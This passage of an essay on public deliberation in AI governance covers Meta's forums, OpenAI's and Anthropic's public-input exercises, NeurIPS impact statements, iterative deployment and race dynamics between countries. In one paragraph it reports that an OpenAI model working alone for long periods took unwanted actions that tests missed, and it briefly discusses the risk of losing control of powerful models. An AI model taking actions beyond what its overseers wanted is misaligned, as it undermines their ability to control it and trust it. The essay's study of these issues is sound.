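| AI has a positive impact | 78 → 82 | 56 → 61 | 66 → 75 | 50 → 54 |
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Chatbots should offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |
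| Chatbots should be humanlike | 48 → 48 | 42 → 40 | 38 → 54 | 39 → 43 |

Deliberation made people more favourable to AI in general but less willing to let companies use their data without telling them. Some of the increases came from people who had answered "don't know" beforehand. Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses the lab, reports that participants in a separate exercise on public services also became more supportive of using AI in decisions about refugee placement, welfare and parole after learning about each case.

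Meta says in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* that the results helped to shape user notifications, its approach to chatbot memory and a more neutral default style. It reports an overwhelming consensus that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know. The survey supports this, with 74% to 84% in favour after deliberation. But Meta's account does not mention that 57% to 65% also wanted chatbots to prioritise standard responses that don't rely on personal data.

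The account also doesn't say what Meta did about romance, on which participants had a clear view. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after the reporters asked about it. The forum had not discussed children separately, but a company closely following the forum's results would probably not have written such a rule.

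Meta's later forums have also concerned product design. According to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa discussed how far AI agents should be personalised. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that participants in a November 2025 forum considered AI wearables such as smart glasses. Their answers could help Meta design the glasses, but the company had already decided to make them.

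### OpenAI's grants and other assemblies

In 2023 OpenAI offered $100,000 each to ten teams to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave, and said that the results would not bind it. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who advised the programme, recalls in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the teams were chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. She is disappointed that the programme never came close to the scale OpenAI's reach could support.

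OpenAI later used public input directly. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to compare possible chatbot responses on contested subjects, and checked their preferences against the Model Spec, the published rules it uses to guide its models' behavior. The company found that people mostly agreed with the rules. It chose which disagreements to act on and changed some rules in response.

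The Collective Intelligence Project calls its own exercises "alignment assemblies". In 2023 it worked with OpenAI to ask about 1,000 Americans which risks from AI mattered most to them. Taiwan's digital ministry, another partner, held one in March 2024, in which about 450 randomly chosen people discussed online scams, including advertisements with AI-generated celebrity endorsements. That July, the legislature passed a law requiring platforms to check who was advertising and making them liable for some losses. Taiwan's assembly had the clearest effect on policy of any exercise here, probably because its sponsor was already preparing to act.

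| Exercise | Stage | Who had to respond | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Society dialogue | Mostly 3 | Nobody | May have reinforced experts' research advice |
| Montreal Declaration | 1 to 3 | Nobody | The declaration's principles |
| Ada Lovelace Institute study | 1 and 3 | Nobody | No traced effect on research |
| US, Colombian and Australian consultations | 3, and partly 1 in Colombia | Ministries, which could reject the comments | An expert group in Australia |
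| Collective Constitutional AI | 2 | Anthropic, for an experimental model | That model, and one principle for Claude |
| Meta's 2023 forum | 2 | Nobody | Notifications, memory and default style, according to Meta |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | 2 | Nobody | Some rules in the Model Spec |
| Taiwan's assembly | 3 | Nobody formally, but the ministry had convened it | Contributed to a law on scam advertising |

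### Asking researchers instead of the public

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, tried to make researchers themselves consider the consequences of their work by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible benefits and harms. Researchers doing theoretical work could write that the question did not apply, and reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

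Supporters of the rule argued that researchers understand their methods best and should not publicise only the benefits. Brent Hecht and colleagues had similarly proposed in 2018 that reviewers across computer science insist that authors disclose likely harms. Opponents replied that researchers had no training in predicting social effects, that the consequences of a mathematical result were too remote to guess, and that authors would write empty paragraphs to satisfy the rule.

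The statements gave both sides some support. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) found that authors discussed bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but that some were much more specific than others. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all the accepted papers and found that engagement varied by subject and type of institution. They concluded that authors needed better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion of what they had written.

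NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement in 2021 and has since used a checklist. In recent versions, authors report whether their paper discusses positive and negative effects on society, or explain why the question does not apply. The 2020 rule reached the people who choose research topics, which most public exercises on AI have failed to do. But it applied only once they had finished the work and were trying to publish it, and it did not require them to consult anyone the results might affect. Some researchers may have chosen a different project next time because of the rule, but nobody has shown that many did.

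### The charge of participation-washing

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues criticised the growing enthusiasm for public involvement. They warned of participation-washing, in which an organisation presents consultation as shared power although participants cannot affect the decision. They also objected that participants often do useful work for a developer with little recognition or reward, and that consultations tend to be brief. They wanted lasting relationships in which communities have real power over a system, including whether anyone builds it.

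The charge fits Colombia's consultation well, since the ministry gave itself six days to consider the answers and marked no changes. It partly fits Meta's forums. Participants deliberated seriously, but outsiders must rely on Meta's word for what it changed, and the answers also served as product research for the company. The share of participants who had used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points during the 2023 forum, so Meta could gain from the event even if it ignored every recommendation.

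Anthropic's experiment is harder to dismiss because the organisers published the votes, the code and their judgement calls, including some they regretted, and trained a model on the result. They were less careful when they wrote that members of the public had "collectively directed" a model's behaviour, because the organisers had chosen the question, the voting method and the cut-off.

Organisers reply that limited influence on a real system is still influence. The Collective Intelligence Project argues in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that written principles let the public steer a model directly. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies, a news site, that the company's commitment to democratic input was "very real" and that more diverse input could only improve its products. The reply is fair where someone can trace a change to the public's input, as with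 Claude's disability principle. A blind or deaf user may benefit from that principle even though nobody consulted the public about whether to build Claude.

But a company can withdraw influence it granted voluntarily, as the 2026 constitution shows. Landemore wants Anthropic to open the next revision to the people who use its models. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, makes a more basic objection. A company that publishes a thorough constitution may appear to have settled questions that belong to legislatures and the public, such as whether armed forces should use AI to choose bombing targets. On this view, a public vote on the constitution's wording could make the problem worse by giving democratic authority to a document the company still controls.

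Companies can ask people about AI's purposes. Landemore reports that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The second question is close to the one advocates of upstream engagement want asked. But the AI interviewed people one at a time, so they could not deliberate, and it interviewed only people who had already chosen to use Claude.

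## Should deliberation wait until AI products exist?

Most public exercises on AI began after a company or ministry had decided what to build. Critics of upstream engagement think this is the right order. Some say people can judge a product better than a research plan. Others say asking earlier costs too much, or that experts should choose.

AI complicates the argument about timing because products already exist and researchers are working on their successors. Landemore notes that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, so people deliberating today can draw on experience using AI. They can discuss the next research directions now or wait to see what they produce.

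### Foresight and reversible decisions

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). By the time a technology's effects are plain, change "has become expensive, difficult and time consuming", as quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025). Waiting for evidence does not bring the power to act on it, which, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, depends on technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support.

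Collingridge's remedy was to keep decisions reversible rather than simply wait, by preferring technologies that people can correct cheaply and by keeping alternatives available. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, connect his work with incrementalism, the practice of moving in small steps. A tax office following this advice might buy an AI system on a two-year contract and keep enough trained staff to do the work without it. The public could discuss which options to keep open before anyone knew which was best.

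Deliberating on purposes also takes less foresight than deliberating on risks. A panel doesn't need to know when AI could replace teachers to discuss whether public money should go towards replacing them. But it still needs some idea of the consequences. Someone who favours automation because it could shorten the working week needs a reason to think employers would share the gains.

The philosopher Seth Lazar defends a modest kind of foresight that could help here. Critics of "anticipatory ethics", the attempt to identify a technology's moral problems in advance, say it spreads companies' hype, distracts from present harms and rests on bad predictions. Lazar accepts that many predictions failed, including the forecast that AI-generated content would by itself destroy democratic institutions. He therefore recommends studying plausible extensions of today's systems, operating within roughly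 today's institutions. Researchers would ask what hazards and opportunities a new capability would create, without predicting how everything will turn out.

Lazar's main evidence is research on discrimination. Researchers warned early that careless use of machine learning would disadvantage minorities, and they proposed ways to prevent it. Lazar credits them with reducing the harm, although nobody can measure exactly by how much.

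For much more capable AI, Lazar suggests starting from a company's stated aim and asking whether society should support it now. A company that wants to build safe superintelligence, for example, should be able to explain how citizens would keep democratic control over it. A public panel could ask for that explanation without making any forecast. If the company had none, the panel would learn something useful about the aim.

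### Learning from released products

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from March 2025, makes the best-known case for learning by releasing systems, which the company calls iterative deployment. A developer releases a system, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. OpenAI says this also gives society time to adapt and lets people enjoy the benefits sooner.

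The argument assumes that progress is continuous. OpenAI expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. Experience with one system is a good guide to the next if the two are similar, but it might not apply after a sudden jump in ability.

The post attributed OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, a language model it initially withheld in 2019, to an older belief that AI would advance in sudden jumps. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research who had worked on that release, disagreed. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage said OpenAI was already practising iterative deployment, because it had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one. He said none of the caution had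 depended on expecting a jump. Brundage feared that the company was now demanding overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before holding anything back, and called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the method works best when developers release models often and change little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would change so little between releases. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz supported releasing models at that point, but only if developers also used the experience to work out when to stop.

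Events in 2026 support part of OpenAI's case. The company gave some staff access to a model that could work alone for long periods, and the model took unwanted actions that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) presents this as evidence for iterative deployment. The episode is good evidence that use reveals problems testing misses. But only OpenAI's staff had used the model, and the public learned only what the company chose to publish.

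The case for waiting is weakest for the most powerful AI, because the public cannot learn from using systems that are never released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report that both companies have models far more powerful than those they have released. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Many employees reportedly no longer believe that the strongest models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only.

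Users of released products learn about what a company built, but not about the research it passed over. A teacher who has used a chatbot for a year can say a lot about chatbots in classrooms, but has no experience of a tutoring tool that nobody funded. That teacher's experience would be valuable evidence in a discussion of what to fund next. OpenAI's post says that societies will have to find ways of "democratically deciding" about the trade-offs, so it does not present release as a substitute for such discussions.

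### The cost of asking first

In his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that governments should allow new technologies by default and deal with problems as they appear, unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. His favourite example is the commercial internet. American policy in the 1990s left companies free to experiment, and nobody could have predicted all the results. On this view, a government that plans around worst-case scenarios may prevent a technology's most beneficial uses from emerging.

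The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen goes further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argues that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and calls them a form of murder. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, makes a milder version of the argument. Austin (2026) quotes him in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* as saying the world "should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology".

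Some supporters of public deliberation also worry about lost benefits. Richard Jones, a physicist who helped run the 2008 nanomedicine workshops, argues in *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* that failing to innovate is irresponsible too. The loss is easy to overlook because the people affected may never know about it, as when patients miss out on a medicine that nobody thought of developing. Organisers can partly correct for this by inviting people who might benefit from the research and by asking experts what society would lose without it.

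The main reply is that firms and funders already choose research directions, so without public deliberation a smaller group decides. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make his trade-off, and that a handful of executives and officials make such decisions without political accountability. Thierer's supporters can answer that customers hold companies to account by refusing to buy, but customers choose among finished products, not research programmes.

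Thierer's argument is strongest against requiring researchers to get public permission before they start. Most upstream deliberation is less restrictive. EPSRC's nanomedicine dialogue, for example, informed one funding call and left scientists free to seek money for other work. A public veto over private research would be much closer to what Thierer fears, so it would need a stronger case about harm.

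### Delay and rivals

Public support for slowing AI is already high in the United States. In five national polls from 2026, 55% to 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that the United States leads China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Polls record reactions rather than considered judgements, but a deliberation that takes years may end after the decisions it was meant to inform have been made.

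Landemore has changed her own plans for this reason. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way*, made the case for citizens' assemblies, groups chosen by lot to mirror a population, as a way to govern AI. In August 2026 Landemore wrote that there may no longer be time to begin with a global assembly held in person. She proposed three tiers instead:

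1. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft statement within months, showing where regions disagree.
2. People from many countries would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems moderating, and could replace its recommendations.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

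If AI advanced faster than expected, the world would at least have the draft. The second tier seems feasible, because Meta held a similar forum in 2022. Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality.

The fastest tier is the least deliberative. It would work more like an enormous survey, and companies with a stake in the answers would run it. Landemore concedes that chatbot users do not represent humanity and that AI models' answers often reflect values more extreme than those of the average person surveyed. She relies on the slower tiers to correct these faults, but their corrections may come too late. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring community assemblies into international AI governance, was still designing its toolkit for those assemblies in September 2026.

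Landemore does not expect the result to be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which courts cannot enforce but governments and campaigners cite. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips. Those penalties would work only if the countries and companies that control the chips agreed to impose them.

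Rivalry between countries is harder to answer, because a quick consultation in one country does not restrain another. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) compare the problem to a "stag hunt", a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, and each may settle for a hare if he doubts the others. Landemore and Tang think a country would prefer a shared slowdown to a temporary lead, but races because it does not trust its rival to slow down too.

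A numerical example shows how much depends on that preference. Suppose that these are the payoffs to one country:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

If the country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing down is better when *p* is above two-thirds, so enough assurance that the rival will slow down can end the race. But if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be worth 2 + 3*p* on average, which is more than 4*p* at every probability. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance would not help without penalties for racing.

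Trump's remark suggests that he values the lead very highly. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) questions the assumption that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage. But governments act on what they believe, so Landemore and Tang need to reassure leaders about each other and also persuade them that winning is worth less than they think.

Landemore and Tang say that assurance requires verification and a witness every side believes. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators employee-like access to their systems. Landemore and Tang doubt that this would satisfy a rival government, because the companies would engage the evaluators and set the risk thresholds. They want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of companies and governments. Such an assembly might be more trustworthy than a company, but it would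 still need technical inspectors to examine data centres, and governments would have to let those inspectors in.

Nobody has shown that China would do so, or that it would accept an assembly's judgement. Concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), but talks between leaders would not by themselves provide inspections. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries could agree on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes without trusting each other. Such an agreement would make a citizens' assembly less necessary as a witness, though the assembly could still help decide which warning signs should stop research.

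The Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". This puts the public's judgement at stage 1. But the statement does not specify how to measure buy-in, for example by poll, referendum or assembly, or whether each country's public would have to agree. The ban also faces the same enforcement problem, since countries that did not observe it could continue development.

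### Which directions remain open?

Some of AI's main directions would now be very hard to reverse, because companies have invested enormous sums in general-purpose models and hundreds of millions of people use them. A panel that recommended against building chatbots would be about as late as "GM Nation?" was for GM crops.

But the direction of the most advanced research is less settled than talk of a race implies. Mills reports that people inside and outside Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to train new models at all. Some insiders expect to work out how to control them, while others want training to stop. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to allow more work on security. This debate is happening at stage 1, but without the public.

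Companies could also choose to keep their strongest models to themselves and offer products built with them for science, mathematics or business. Tang wants developers to concentrate on assistive AI, which strengthens people's ability to act for themselves, and not just on a centralised "super-AI" that holds people's personal data. A government can favour one of these directions through research grants and its own purchases, even if it cannot tell a foreign company what to build.

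### Experts and citizens

People who agree that society should steer research early may still want experts to do the steering. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that protect people and slowing down those that endanger them, so that the protection arrives first. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) describes efforts that fit this idea, without using the term. Campaigners want to slow the release of increasingly unsafe models, partly to allow time to develop AI that is safe by design. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, leads the science at LawZero, an organisation associated with developing such AI.

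This strategy rejects the advice to wait for products, but it does not have to involve the public. Specialists could compare the dangers of two research programmes and advise a government to fund the safer one. They are better placed than a citizens' panel to judge whether a safety technique works. But they are not trained to judge how many years of medical progress people should give up for a lower risk of disaster, or whether superintelligence is worth pursuing even if it is safe.

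In *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia Chwalisz, founder of DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, says that experts can tell people what is possible but the public must decide through deliberation what is desirable. The blog post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes that an assembly set out society's values and how much risk society will accept. Specialists would diagnose technical failures, a task that requires speed and sometimes secrecy. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that an assembly had set in advance, and an assembly would later review whether they had acted legitimately.

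The post's example is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned an emissions target into policy proposals and considered who should bear the burden. The convention shows that citizens can apply values to a complicated subject. But it began with the target, so it is weaker evidence that an assembly can choose the purpose.

The division would face a harder test if a company wanted to use a powerful new model to speed up its own research. An assembly might allow this only if the chance of losing control of the model was very small. Specialists would then estimate that chance. If they disagreed as widely as the insiders Mills interviewed, the assembly would have to decide how cautious to be when the experts cannot settle the facts. It would also need to hear the disagreement directly, since a single agreed estimate would hide that choice.

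Whoever prepares the options can also make choices meant for the citizens. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes a representative council of 100 Americans, who would spend three months learning about AI and then serve for two years. They would select three constitutions for AI systems from a pool that includes drafts by the leading companies, but would not write any. AI experts in government and industry would compile the council's training materials. If every draft assumed that companies should pursue superintelligence, the council could choose only how a superintelligent system should behave. To have a say in AI's purpose, the council would need the power to reject all the drafts, ask for new ones and call its own experts.
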